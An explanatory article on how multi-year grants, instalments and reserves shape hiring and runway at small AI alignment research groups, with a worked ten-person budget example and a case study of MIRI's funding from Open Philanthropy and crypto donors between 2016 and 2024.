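# Multi-year grants and the planning of small AI alignment research groups

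## How a small research group plans around a grant

AI alignment research is the study of how to build AI systems that do what people intend and stay under human control. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, an announcement by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), says the reason to start early is that methods suited to today's models may not work for more capable ones. The large AI companies employ many of the researchers. Others work in nonprofit institutes, in university groups, or as independent researchers living on small grants, as McAleese describes in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (2025).

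A multi-year grant specifies support for two or more years, paid at once or in installments. A group of ten people may get half or more of its income from one such grant. The grant's length and how firmly the funder has committed to paying it then limit whom the group can hire and what research it can start.

### Where the money comes from

Few customers pay for alignment research. Coefficient Giving (2025), the largest funder in the field, says this is because a company benefits immediately from making its AI more capable, while the risks are uncertain, distant and borne mostly by other people. In 2017, donors gave about $9 million for AI safety, the wider field that includes alignment. Coefficient alone gave over $400 million in 2025 and plans to give over $1 billion in 2026, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a careers guide from 80,000 Hours, a charity that Coefficient funds.

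*It looks like there are some good funding opportunities* (Todd, 2024) estimates that Good Ventures, the foundation behind Coefficient, supplied more than half of all philanthropic AI safety funding in late 2024, and often 80 percent of the income of a group it supported. Other funders have grown since. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from summer 2026, roughly estimates that Coefficient's peers will together give about $780 million in 2026, which still leaves Coefficient with more than half. Much of the next round of funding will come from shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, as The Next Web reported in *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, so even a larger number of funders may still depend on how those two companies fare.

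In 2017, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) made a large grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. It aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget and usually avoided covering more than half of any group's budget. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) quotes the reason for this policy, which is that heavy reliance on one donor makes a group's funding "fragile". Todd's 80 percent figure suggests that the policy was hard to follow where other donors were scarce.

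Besides individual donors, these funders matter most to the groups whose planning is on record:

- Open Philanthropy took the name Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. It recommends grants mainly for Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and now pools other donors' money too.
- The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes money chiefly from the investor Jaan Tallinn, about $35 million in 2025.
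- The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects, and depends on other funders for much of its own money.
- The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 on money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and closed that November, when the exchange went bankrupt.
- The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a California charity, gave MIRI $600,000 in 2019.
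- The Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute runs with government, company and charity partners, has £27 million and chose its first 60 grantees from more than 800 applications. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced a $7.5 million contribution.
- The Foresight Institute, a California nonprofit, supports AI safety projects through a programme of "AI nodes".
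- Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, mostly funds academics.
- Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and runs funds of its own.
- The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) pools several donors' money for urgent gaps.
- The AI Safety Fund is a $10 million programme that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, announced in 2023.
- The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University, is among the backers in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).
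- Lightcone Commons, new in 2026, plans four grant rounds a year with first money from Tallinn, Moskovitz, LTFF and others.

### What a group can count on

A commitment is money a funder has bound itself to pay, while money it only hopes or intends to give is a forecast. This distinction is clearer in law than in practice. Under Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, staff first approve a grant conditionally, and a partner institution then runs legal checks before anyone can guarantee payment. Over 99.5 percent of conditionally approved grants have gone through, so a director who counts on such an approval takes a small risk. A programme officer's enthusiasm before approval is much weaker evidence that the money will arrive.

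Reserves are money that a group holds and does not owe. Runway is how long the group can keep operating on its reserves and committed income. Both depend on how the group is allowed to spend its money. A recipient may spend general support on anything within its mission, including next year's rent. A restricted grant pays for particular work, and Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* tells grantees to return any money left at the end of the project or to ask for an extension. A group can therefore save general support for a bad year, but it cannot build much of a reserve from restricted grants.

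Within these rules, a funder can structure an award in several ways, which differ in who bears the risk if plans or circumstances change.

Paying the full grant at the start protects the group best. The funder can no longer withdraw, and its later losses do not affect the group unless they lead to a clawback. A clawback is a legal demand, usually in a bankruptcy, that a recipient return money already paid. The funder bears the risk that the work disappoints, and it gives up option value, which is the value of being able to decide later, when it knows more.

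When a funder with a fixed yearly budget charges the full cost of a multi-year grant to the first year, it has less money for other applicants that year. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) began doing this with more of its multi-year awards in 2025. ACT for NIH's *Increased Use of Multi-Year Funding Reduces Chances of Research Ideas Being Funded* (2025), a leaflet against the change, gives the example of a $2 million grant that is charged entirely to year one and leaves three other grants unfunded. NIH made fewer awards in the 2025 fiscal year than its average for the three years before, although it spent more, and the Congressional Research Service's *NIH Grants Policy Under the Second Trump Administration* (2026) names the new policy as a likely contributor. NIH proposes to go further in 2027 and fund every year of each competing research project grant at the outset, according to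 *NIH Forward Funding*, a guide from the Association of American Medical Colleges.

When a grant is paid in equal instalments, the funder holds the money for longer. MIRI's 2017 award, for example, had three annual instalments of $1.25 million. If the later payments are commitments, the funder still bears the risk of poor results, but the group depends on the funder staying solvent until the last payment clears. The group also bears the risk of its own growth, because the payments stay the same as its budget rises. An instalment of $1.25 million covers half of a $2.5 million budget but only a third of a $3.75 million one.

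With milestone payments, the funder releases an instalment only when the group has done agreed work or when the funder judges the work satisfactory. 80,000 Hours lists a guarantee of further money for reaching milestones among the conditions a grantmaker can set. Milestone payments move the risk of failure to the group, and they suit research less well than construction because a careful team may find after a year that its idea does not work. Unless the agreement counts that finding as a result, the team loses its next payment. Even a successful team must pay salaries while the funder decides whether to release the next instalment.

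A funder can also commit to the first year and leave later years open. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) calls this a continuing grant. NSF's *Standard and Continuing Grants* says the agency intends to pay for further periods "provided funds are available and the results achieved warrant further support". A group that does good work can therefore still lose later funding if the agency's budget falls short. An NSF standard grant includes no such statement, and the researcher must submit a new proposal for any further support. Continuing grants are an old practice, and the current NSF guide still has a section on them.

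Private funders sometimes guarantee a minimum for a later year before deciding the total. MIRI (2019) announced that a two-year grant from Open Philanthropy had brought its total from that funder to about $2.31 million for 2019. The 2020 total was undecided but would be at least about $1.06 million. MIRI could safely plan on that minimum but could only guess at anything above it.

Some donors give all the money at once but limit how fast the recipient may spend it. In 2021 an anonymous donor gave MIRI cryptocurrency, which MIRI sold for $15,592,829. Under the terms described in MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021), it could spend at most $2.5 million of this in each year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5.6 million or so from 2025. The donor bears the risk that the group will change direction, since the money has already been given.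 The group does not have to worry about a missed payment, but it cannot spend later years' money early if several excellent candidates apply at once. Its bank balance is also larger than the amount it can use for this year's salaries.

The weakest arrangement for a group is a one-year grant that it hopes to renew. A renewal is a new grant to the same group when the old one ends, and the funder can refuse it. Coefficient investigates each renewal afresh, though this may be quicker than the original investigation. Good performance helps, but a group can do all it promised and still be refused if the funder runs short of money and raises its funding bar, the lowest expected value per dollar at which it will make a grant.

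In 2025, LTFF turned down a funding application from Apart Research, a nonprofit that runs AI safety research events and projects. Apart's leaders had felt confident of getting the money because the group had outperformed its last grant. By Apart's account, the proposal ranked second among those its investigator handled, but LTFF was short of funds and rejected it because of its size. In a reply in *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding*, Apart also blames slow answers from funders for the lateness of its public appeal, which sought $954,800, about a year's budget, in three weeks. Its leaders describe their mistake as misjudging the funder's finances, which a grantee can rarely see. This is the applicant's version, and the fund may have weighed other things.

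When they stop funding a group, some funders make a last "exit grant" to give it time to adjust. According to Coefficient Giving's *The Farm Animal Welfare Grantee Experience*, its farm animal programme often funds a group it drops for one more year at the same annual level. But it decides case by case and guarantees nothing, so a prudent group doesn't count on an exit grant when working out how long its money will last.

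### Why staff are the hard part

A research group has little to cut except staff. Of the $954,800 that Apart sought, $691,200 was pay for eight posts. MIRI also expected to spend its 2017 grant mostly on salaries, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017). McAleese's rule of thumb is that an employee costs a group about twice their gross salary once taxes, benefits, offices and computing are included. The actual ratio varies widely. Tax returns show that total spending was 1.6 times wages at MIRI and 3.3 times wages at Redwood Research, another alignment nonprofit. Cost per post also varies widely. Apart's budget comes to about $119,000 a post. The baseline plan in *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), by Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to very advanced AI, comes to $4.1 million for 12.93 full-time posts, or about $317,000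 each.

A group can cancel a conference at a month's notice, but a researcher who has left another job, and perhaps moved country, expects the post to last for years and may need much of the first year to become productive. Researchers also have unusually good alternatives. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported in *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* that EleutherAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI systems make decisions, has lost employees to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at three or four times their pay. Someone who accepts a large pay cut has reason to ask how long the money will last. How quickly a grant arrives also matters. A Coefficient grantmaker told 80,000 Hours that two researchers who left a major AI company to found a new group would probably have taken other offers if the grant had come more slowly.

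Reserves let a director answer such a candidate honestly. After large gifts roughly tripled its reserves in early 2026, MIRI expected to be "much more confident in making new hires" (*Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser*, 2026).

Long waits for funding make this planning harder. A typical Coefficient investigation takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time, but complex and multi-year commitments usually take four to six months. Internal approval often adds a week or two. Payment then took a median of 22 days for US nonprofits in 2024, 40 for nonprofits elsewhere and 76 for universities outside the United States. An American group that wants a multi-year grant should therefore allow five to seven months between first serious contact and payment. Shorter grants can move faster. In its *Request for Proposals* (2025) for technical safety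 research, Open Philanthropy expected single projects to typically run from six months to two years. It promised a reply to a 300-word outline within two weeks and aimed to decide about two months after receiving the full proposal. SFF's 2026 rounds closed between April and July, with recommendations due between September and November, so a group that misses the deadline may have to wait until the next year.

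### Ten people, $2 million and a three-year grant

Suppose that a group of ten costs $2.5 million a year, or $250,000 a head. It holds $2 million in reserves and has a three-year general support grant of $1.25 million a year, all of it committed. (The grant covers half the budget, as Open Philanthropy meant to do for MIRI in 2017.) If the grant money arrives evenly through the year, the runway is the reserves divided by the yearly gap between cost and committed income:

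$2.0M ÷ ($2.5M − $1.25M) = 1.6 years

Two good candidates now apply. Hiring both would raise the yearly cost to $3 million and the gap to $1.75 million, so the same $2 million would last a little under fourteen months.

The director also expects about $0.75 million a year from individual donors who have given before but haven't committed to giving again. If the director counts these gifts, the original ten cost only $0.5 million a year more than the group's income. Over three years, that shortfall would use $1.5 million of the reserves and leave $0.5 million.

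| Income the director counts | Ten staff | Twelve staff |
|---|---|---|
| Grant only | 1.6 years | 1.1 years |
| Grant and half the hoped-for gifts | 2.3 years | 1.5 years |
| Grant and all the hoped-for gifts | Three years, with $0.5M left | 2.0 years |

Suppose the board will approve a new post only if the group can pay everyone for two years. If the director counts all the gifts in the forecast, the group can just meet that requirement with the two hires. With only committed income, it falls a little over ten months short with the hires and nearly five months short without them. The candidates, the grant and the bank balance are the same in both calculations, which differ only in whether the director relies on donors to give what they haven't yet committed.

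The group risks more by hiring two researchers than by not hiring them. If it hires them and no gifts come in the first year, it ends that year with $0.25 million instead of the expected $1 million, enough for about seven more weeks at twelve staff. Without the hires, it would have $0.75 million and seven months to raise money or shrink. If it doesn't hire and every gift arrives, it has gone without two researchers unnecessarily. Even then, it could not have kept both for the full three years, because twelve people would need $1 million more than the grant, gifts and reserves provide. The $0.5 million surplus would pay for one extra researcher for two years.

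The payment schedule also affects how long the group can keep its staff. If the funder paid all $3.75 million on the first day, the group would have $5.75 million and could employ its ten people for 2.3 years without any gifts. If the funder instead paid $1.25 million at the start of each year, the group would run out of money after 1.8 years, about ten weeks before the third payment. To reach that payment, it would have to borrow or cut staff. Instalments do guard against overspending, however. A group that spends a lump sum at this rate has nothing left for the last eight months of the grant period, while under instalments the final $1.25 million would still support five people for a year.

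The director has to apply for new funding well before the money runs out. Counting only committed income, the team of ten runs out in month 20, so the director should start applying for another multi-year grant between months 12 and 14. With twelve staff, the director should start between months 7 and 9, when the new researchers may have little finished work to show a funder. If all the gifts arrive and the team of ten reaches the end of its grant with $0.5 million, that would cover another ten weeks without other income. The director would still have to start applying for the next grant about halfway through the third year.

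## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2016 to 2020: instalments and undecided later years

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and turned to full-time technical research in 2013. Open Philanthropy made four main awards to MIRI between 2016 and 2020, totalling about $14.6 million. In most of those years MIRI published a budget and a hiring target, and later reported what it had spent. Open Philanthropy published its reasons for each award, at length in 2016 and in a few lines by 2020. These records show what MIRI planned after each award and how far it got.

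### 2016: a small grant in place of a large one

Open Philanthropy first considered committing about $1.5 million a year to MIRI for two years. It estimated that this would have closed much of MIRI's funding gap and let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers. MIRI had seven technical researchers at the time and had signed two more. MIRI also expected $1.6 million to $2 million from other sources that year, so the grant would have immediately raised its income to between $3.1 million and $3.5 million. That was within the $3 million to $4 million budget at which MIRI (2016) planned to stop growing, with 13 to 17 technical staff and two years of runway.

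Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 for one year instead, mainly because it doubted the research. MIRI had sent it five recent papers and results, most of them by newer staff. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff because it wanted to know whether one more hire would contribute much. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics reviewed the work, and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda behind it. The agenda, Agent Foundations, was mathematical work on how a highly reliable AI system should reason, for instance about logical statements that would take too much computation to check.

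Most reviewers found the papers technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. Its advisers agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy also worried that MIRI had little contact with academic machine learning and that its communication style had put off mainstream researchers.

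MIRI (2016) accepted much of the criticism as reasonable but argued that two of the papers the reviewers liked least had led directly to a stronger, then unpublished result, "logical induction". It had also predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because they would not have time for enough discussion. If that was right, the funder could not learn much from the review about MIRI's progress.

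Open Philanthropy had reasons to give something. It was unsure of its own assessment, because MIRI had worked on the problem for years when few others did, and few people were qualified to judge the results. It credited MIRI with explaining the alignment problem early and with helping other useful researchers get started. MIRI's senior staff had also spent a lot of time on the review, and Open Philanthropy thought that alone deserved some payment. Holden Karnofsky, then its executive director, and his colleagues thought one could argue for any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year. They chose the amount they felt would most accurately signal their attitude to MIRI.

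The size of the grant therefore reflected the funder's opinion more than MIRI's hiring plan. It was also a small part of what Open Philanthropy spent in the field. In *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*, Karnofsky put the year's grants on risks from advanced AI at about $11 million, including $5.56 million to start a new centre at the University of California, Berkeley.

Open Philanthropy described its expectations for later years in more detail than is usual for a one-year award. It saw a "strong chance" of renewing the grant after a year, partly because recurring support would help MIRI plan. It expected to reassess MIRI more deeply after two years, and thought it unlikely that it would keep renewing beyond two or three years without a stronger case for the research.

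In the meantime, MIRI's hiring depended on small donors. It entered its autumn fundraiser with about 14 months of runway at its expected 2017 budget of $2 million to $2.2 million, and it wanted to keep at least a year. It planned to grow cautiously if it raised $750,000 and to take more chances on hiring if it raised $1 million, even at some risk of its runway falling below a year. Donors gave about $589,000 by the deadline.

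The shortfall limited recruitment. MIRI reported in its *Post-fundraiser update* (2016) that it wanted to employ several potential researchers for three-month trials but could not afford to try them all. Another $75,000 a year would probably pay for one more trial over the next 18 months. MIRI also planned to use the next two months to judge how stable its donors' support was. If they made up the missing $160,000, it would consider their support fairly stable and quickly spend new donations on hiring researchers. If they didn't, it would build up a longer runway before growing much. Donors closed the gap by 22 December. A two-year commitment of $1.5 million a year would have made this test largely unnecessary.

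### 2017: three instalments and a plan for ten hires

In October 2017, a year ahead of the planned reassessment, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years. MIRI had by then published its work on logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. Open Philanthropy had received a very positive review of this work from a machine learning researcher who cared about AI safety and was regarded as outstanding in the field. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of that standing who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work.

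Although Open Philanthropy was still sceptical, given the balance of its advisers' opinions, it now thought there was a much more robust case that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". Its other reason was that it worried less about a large grant looking like a stronger endorsement than it intended. In 2016 it had made few grants in the field, but it had since made several more to other groups. MIRI could improve its chances of a good review by publishing better work, but it could not control how many other grants its funder made.

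The yearly instalment of $1.25 million was half of MIRI's conservative estimate of what it could usefully spend in each year from 2018 to 2020. MIRI says that the increase was conditional on its raising the other half elsewhere, and that the limit of half was meant to keep a group's funding from becoming fragile, make it easier to coordinate with other funders, and help grantees stay independent. Open Philanthropy, MIRI's largest funder, was open to giving more if MIRI could spend the money well and other donors also gave enough to keep Open Philanthropy's share at or below half.

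On 1 December, MIRI (2017) published the plan it had built on this income. It wanted to hire about ten researchers in two years, mostly software engineers, for new research directions that involved more experiments. It expected hiring to be easier because recruits no longer all had to be capable of independent mathematical research. It forecast budgets of $2.8 million for 2018 and $3.5 million for 2019. Its reserves and the 2018 instalment would leave it with about nine months of runway at the start of 2019.

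Nine months of a $3.5 million budget is about $2.6 million, and the 2018 instalment accounts for nearly half of that. Without it, MIRI would have expected to enter 2019 with under five months of runway. The nine-month figure excludes the last instalment, due later in 2019, which would bring the total to about 13 months.

Just after securing three years of support, MIRI also raised its reserve target from one year to a year and a half because it had grown. In 2019 the fixed instalment would pay for only about four months of the planned budget.

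The new reserve rule explains the size of the fundraiser. MIRI needed about $2.6 million more to extend its runway from nine months to eighteen at the 2019 budget. It assumed that about a third of its gifts before 2019, excluding Open Philanthropy's, would arrive during the fundraiser. A third of $2.6 million is close to $850,000, its target for carrying out the full two-year plan.

Donors gave about $2.5 million in that campaign. Cryptocurrency prices were near a peak, and cryptocurrency made up 42 percent of MIRI's contributions in 2017. MIRI spent just over $3.75 million in 2018, a third more than it had forecast, according to *2018 in review* (2019). The instalment therefore covered a third of the budget instead of half. MIRI ran eight workshops for computer scientists, hosted nine research interns for about $170,000, and spent around $300,000 more than planned on securing and fitting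 out a new office. MIRI (2018) also listed higher pay for new technical staff and for existing staff who had earlier asked for low salaries to keep costs down.

MIRI added three researchers in 2018, and by the following May it thought that six to eight by the end of 2019 was more likely than ten. It had about a year and a half of reserves, as its new rule required. Its fundraising rule was to raise enough each year to pay for the next, which it thought suited a quickly growing group that had healthy reserves and spent most of its money on researchers' salaries. It now expected to spend $4.8 million in 2019, with a range of $4.4 million to $5.5 million, and nearly all the uncertainty came from how many people it would hire.

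### 2019: a guaranteed minimum for the following year

In February 2019 Open Philanthropy added a two-year grant of $2,112,500, and a committee set the amount. According to Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, the members were staff and outside advisers who knew the groups under consideration. They read material from each group and discussed how much more money it could use. Each member then divided a set budget among the groups and could save some of it, and Open Philanthropy averaged the allocations. It preferred averaging to a majority vote or a consensus in order to leave room for individual judgement.

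Open Philanthropy said it needed the committee because, as its grantees grew, it had found it hard to decide how large each grant should be. It also thought it didn't understand the grantees well enough to oversee them, given how much of their money it provided. It warned that individual donors sometimes overestimated the depth of its investigations. It kept the committee until February 2022.

Averaging helps a grantee because one member's change of mind does much less damage than it would if a single programme officer made the decision. Suppose five members vote to give a group $1 million, $2 million, $2 million, $3 million and $4.5 million. The group gets $2.5 million, and if the most sceptical member changes their vote to zero, it still gets $2.3 million. But the result also depends on the size of the budget and on how promising the other groups look, and a grantee can see little of either.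 No single member can say in advance what the group will receive next year.

The new grant overlapped with the last instalment of the old one. Half of $2,112,500 is $1,056,250, so MIRI could expect the following amounts:

2019: $1,250,000 + $1,056,250 = $2,306,250

2020: $1,056,250, plus whatever the committee decided later

MIRI (2019) rounded these amounts to $2.31 million for 2019 and a minimum of about $1.06 million for 2020. In 2018 MIRI had received $1.4 million, made up of the regular instalment and $150,000 for a programme to retrain people for alignment work. Its guaranteed funding rose by about two thirds in 2019 and was set to fall by more than half in 2020. The drop came from the end date of the 2017 grant, not from a decision to cut funding.

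In November 2019, Open Philanthropy raised the two-year total to $2,652,500. A few months later, MIRI still put the 2020 payment at about $1.06 million, so the extra $540,000 probably arrived in 2019 and did not raise the 2020 minimum.

MIRI kept growing anyway. By December 2019, it had eight more researchers than two years before, counting one on a six-month trial, and a ninth was due to start in February, which would bring the research team to 20 (MIRI, 2019). It spent about $6 million in 2019, above the top of its forecast range. It planned to spend $6.8 million in 2020 and to add about ten more researchers by the end of 2021. The guaranteed money from Open Philanthropy would pay for roughly eight weeks of the 2020 budget.

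How safe this was depends on what MIRI counted as reserves. A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, asked whether any large and likely grants were missing from MIRI's fundraising figures. MIRI (2019) replied that it had counted every grant it knew it would receive or thought very likely, and had left out any grant whose arrival, size or structure was uncertain. Its reserves therefore included some money it did not yet hold, but no guess at what Open Philanthropy's committee might add.

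On this measure, MIRI expected to have 1.25 to 1.5 years of reserves if it raised $1 million in December. It raised $601,120, with no donation above $100,000. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020) put the reserves at 1.2 to 1.4 years, a little below its target. MIRI still expected to pursue most of its growth plans.

MIRI had counted on BERI to repeat its 2019 grant of $600,000 in early 2020, but BERI gave $300,000. At a budget of $6.8 million, the missing $300,000 was about 16 days of spending, which a group with more than a year's spending in reserve can absorb. For a ten-person group that spends $2.5 million a year, it would be more than six weeks. A smaller group would be safer counting only the smallest amount a likely funder might give.

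### 2020: more than half of the budget

The undecided part of the 2020 money turned out to be much larger than the guaranteed part. In February, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $7,703,750 over two years. MIRI (2020) added this to the second half of the 2019 grant and spread the total over 2020 and 2021:

($7,703,750 + $1,056,250) ÷ 2 = $4,380,000 a year

That was about four times the minimum MIRI had been able to count on for 2020. MIRI later listed $4.38 million in support from Open Philanthropy for that year, which suggests that the new grant paid about $3.32 million in 2020 and the rest in 2021. If so, Open Philanthropy used the new grant to fill the gap left by the overlapping end dates and to give MIRI two years of level funding.

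MIRI calculated that $4.38 million was roughly 60 percent of its predicted budgets, which implies spending of about $7.3 million a year. The earlier aim of half would have been $3.65 million, about $730,000 a year less than the new support. Open Philanthropy's share of MIRI's income was larger, at nearly 70 percent for 2020, when MIRI listed $903,000 from SFF and about $1.1 million from other contributors. The 2017 condition would have required other donors to match the grant, but they gave less than half as much.

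Open Philanthropy published no new argument for the increase. In a few sentences about the award, it wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before and that the committee's combined judgements had set the figure. MIRI said it was in an "unexpectedly good position". In 2017 MIRI had at least learned which result had impressed its funder, but it could learn little from the 2020 explanation about why its support had nearly doubled or what might reduce it again.

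Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, had recently agreed to fund some of Open Philanthropy's grants and was to supply $1.46 million of this one. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2020) records the remaining $6,243,750. Open Philanthropy later decided not to go ahead with the partnership, but other funders paid Delo's share, so MIRI received the same amount. If Delo had promised the $1.46 million to MIRI directly, MIRI would have had to replace a fifth of the award itself.

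MIRI spent slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020 against a forecast of $6.8 million, largely because it moved staff to more rural areas and took other precautions during the pandemic. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported in December that the main project among the research directions begun in 2017 had "largely failed". Nate Soares, the executive director, did not know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. Some of the staff who had worked on those directions were leaving, while others were trying to rescue the work or exploring new ideas. MIRI had recruited engineers for this programme since 2017, and a year before the update it had planned to add ten more researchers.

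The second year of the grant mattered a great deal at that point. It was general support, so MIRI could spend it on looking for a new strategy. MIRI held no fundraiser that winter, choosing to wait until its plans were more solid. With a one-year grant, it would have had to ask for a renewal within weeks of announcing the failure. The commitment looks less attractive from the funder's side, because Open Philanthropy still owed about $4.38 million to a group whose largest project had just failed, less than a year after the award. Soares argued that a group working under a deadline should drop a slow line of research early. MIRI might have found it harder to admit that the project had failed if its next payment had depended on the project's success.

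### What the grants can be shown to have changed

| Year | MIRI's forecast | Actual spending | Support from Open Philanthropy | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $1.83M | $1.73M | $0.50M | 29% |
| 2017 | $2.0M–$2.2M | $2.1M | $1.25M | 60% |
| 2018 | $2.8M | $3.75M | $1.40M | 37% |
| 2019 | $4.8M | $6M | $2.31M | 38% |
| 2020 | $6.8M | $7.4M | $4.38M | 59% |

The 2017 share is misleadingly high because the first instalment arrived late in the year and was meant for spending from 2018 onward. If the November addition came in 2019, the share for that year rises to about 47 percent.

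From 2018, MIRI spent more than it forecast every year but hired more slowly than it hoped. In December 2017 it planned to add ten researchers and spend $6.3 million over two years. It added eight and spent about $9.75 million. Some of the extra money went to recruiting through workshops and internships, and some to better pay and a better office. The spending probably helped, since one workshop participant joined full-time in 2018 and about ten others had a good chance of joining within a year.

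This makes it hard to say what the declined 2016 grant would have achieved. MIRI lacked money for researcher trials that autumn, which supports Open Philanthropy's estimate of four to six extra hires. But in 2017, MIRI added fewer people on net than it had budgeted for because more researchers left than expected. A larger grant might have reduced that turnover by paying for higher salaries, or it might have gone unspent while MIRI looked for suitable people.

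The 2017 grant probably mattered less to the 2018 hires than its size suggests. MIRI raised just over $5.1 million in 2018, of which Open Philanthropy gave $1.4 million. The other $3.7 million nearly covered the year's spending. One anonymous donor gave $1.02 million, and MIRI credited its faster growth to the wider surge in donations at the end of 2017. MIRI's new research directions would also have changed its hiring whoever funded it, because it needed engineers for them, and engineers were easier to find. The instalments still lengthened its runway, and MIRI expected them to have "a major effect" on its plans. How much more slowly it would have hired without them is unknown.

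The grants may also have affected what other donors gave. An endorsement from a large funder can attract donations, and the half-of-budget condition gave MIRI's supporters a reason to contribute. But MIRI's winter campaigns raised about $2.5 million in 2017, $947,000 in 2018 and $601,000 in 2019, while Open Philanthropy's support grew. MIRI offered eight possible explanations for the 2019 result, including lower cryptocurrency prices, a change in tax law and its policy of keeping most research private. It did not list Open Philanthropy's grants among them, but it suggested that some donors might see less value in giving to a group with a much larger budget. If so, part of each grant replaced other people's gifts. Three years of totals are not enough to show whether this happened, because the 2017 peak was exceptional and a campaign's result usually depended on one to four large donors.

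The effect of the 2020 award is better documented. By its own measure, MIRI began that year with 1.2 to 1.4 years of reserves, or about $8.2 million to $9.5 million at its planned budget, including $1.06 million that Open Philanthropy had already promised. Subtracting the year's actual spending and the $300,000 that BERI did not give, and adding roughly $1.7 million in other new gifts, would have left between $2 million and $3.5 million in December without the new award. That is four to six months of MIRI's expected 2021 budget. With the award, it had about a year and a half of reserves, counting the money still due.

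The calculation is rough, and MIRI might have spent less or asked donors for more if the committee had given it nothing. But without the award, it would probably have had to cut staff or raise money quickly while it had no settled research plan. MIRI (2024) noted that it had not run a formal fundraiser since 2019, both because it received major support in 2020 and 2021 and because it had reduced its ambitions for alignment research while it reconsidered its strategy.

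## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2021 to 2026: a gift released year by year while the mission changed

Within months of announcing that its main research project had largely failed, MIRI received almost $20 million from two cryptocurrency holders. The larger gift came from an anonymous investor who had given MIRI $1.01 million in 2017. This time the investor donated 3,001 MKR, the voting tokens of MakerDAO, a project that issues a digital currency designed to keep a stable price. MIRI sold them for $15,592,829. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, then gave 1,050 ether worth $4,378,159.

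MIRI announced no conditions on Buterin's gift. It could spend only $2.5 million a year of the larger gift until 2025, when the remaining $5.6 million became available.

### How the yearly limit worked

Unlike the later instalments of MIRI's 2017 grant, this money was already in MIRI's account, so the donor could not withdraw it. Selling the tokens at once also protected MIRI from a fall in their price. If the donor had kept them and sold some each year, the size of each payment would have depended on that year's market.

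In return, MIRI had to look after the money while it waited. By late 2024 it had invested most of its reserves in stocks and bonds. According to the tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, MIRI spent $3.4 million more than its income in 2022, but its net assets (what it owned minus what it owed) fell by $5.9 million. The other $2.4 million was probably a drop in the value of its investments.

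| Year | Spending | New contributions | Most it could spend from the restricted gift | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $7.7M | $7.6M | – | $9.6M |
| 2021 | $6.8M | $25.8M | $2.5M | $29.6M |
| 2022 | $5.3M | $1.6M | $2.5M | $23.8M |
| 2023 | $6.9M | $1.2M | $2.5M | $19.7M |
| 2024 | $6.5M | $0.6M | $2.5M | $15.2M |

The yearly allowance could pay for between 36 and 47 percent of MIRI's spending from 2021 to 2024. The limit probably never stopped MIRI from hiring anyone, because it had so much other money. MIRI ended 2024 with $15.2 million. Assuming it had used each year's allowance in full, only $5.6 million of that was still locked, and it could have spent the other $9.6 million sooner.

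The limit would have constrained a group with no other income much more. At $250,000 per employee, such a group could have employed only ten people until 2025. For MIRI, the limit mainly guaranteed a minimum reserve. Even if it spent all its other money, it would start 2025 with about $5.6 million, or ten months of spending at the 2024 rate, unless its investments did badly.

### From alignment research to public communication

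MIRI had started to rethink its strategy before either gift arrived. In December 2020 it listed three possibilities: hosting a wider variety of research approaches, committing to a new approach after a period of exploration, or carrying ideas from the failed project into a different form. All three were plans for alignment research, and none involved campaigning or government policy.

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan, supporting its existing research on a smaller scale and discussing AI risk with other researchers. Its yearly spending fell by 31 percent between 2020 and 2022. The staff shrank less than that figure suggests, because the 2020 total included the cost of moving people during the pandemic. Salaries in its tax filings fell by only 14 percent, from $4.1 million to $3.5 million. MIRI's team was largest in 2020. Intellispect's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute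 Inc*, another summary of the filings, lists 32 employees for 2022, which may include people who left during the year.

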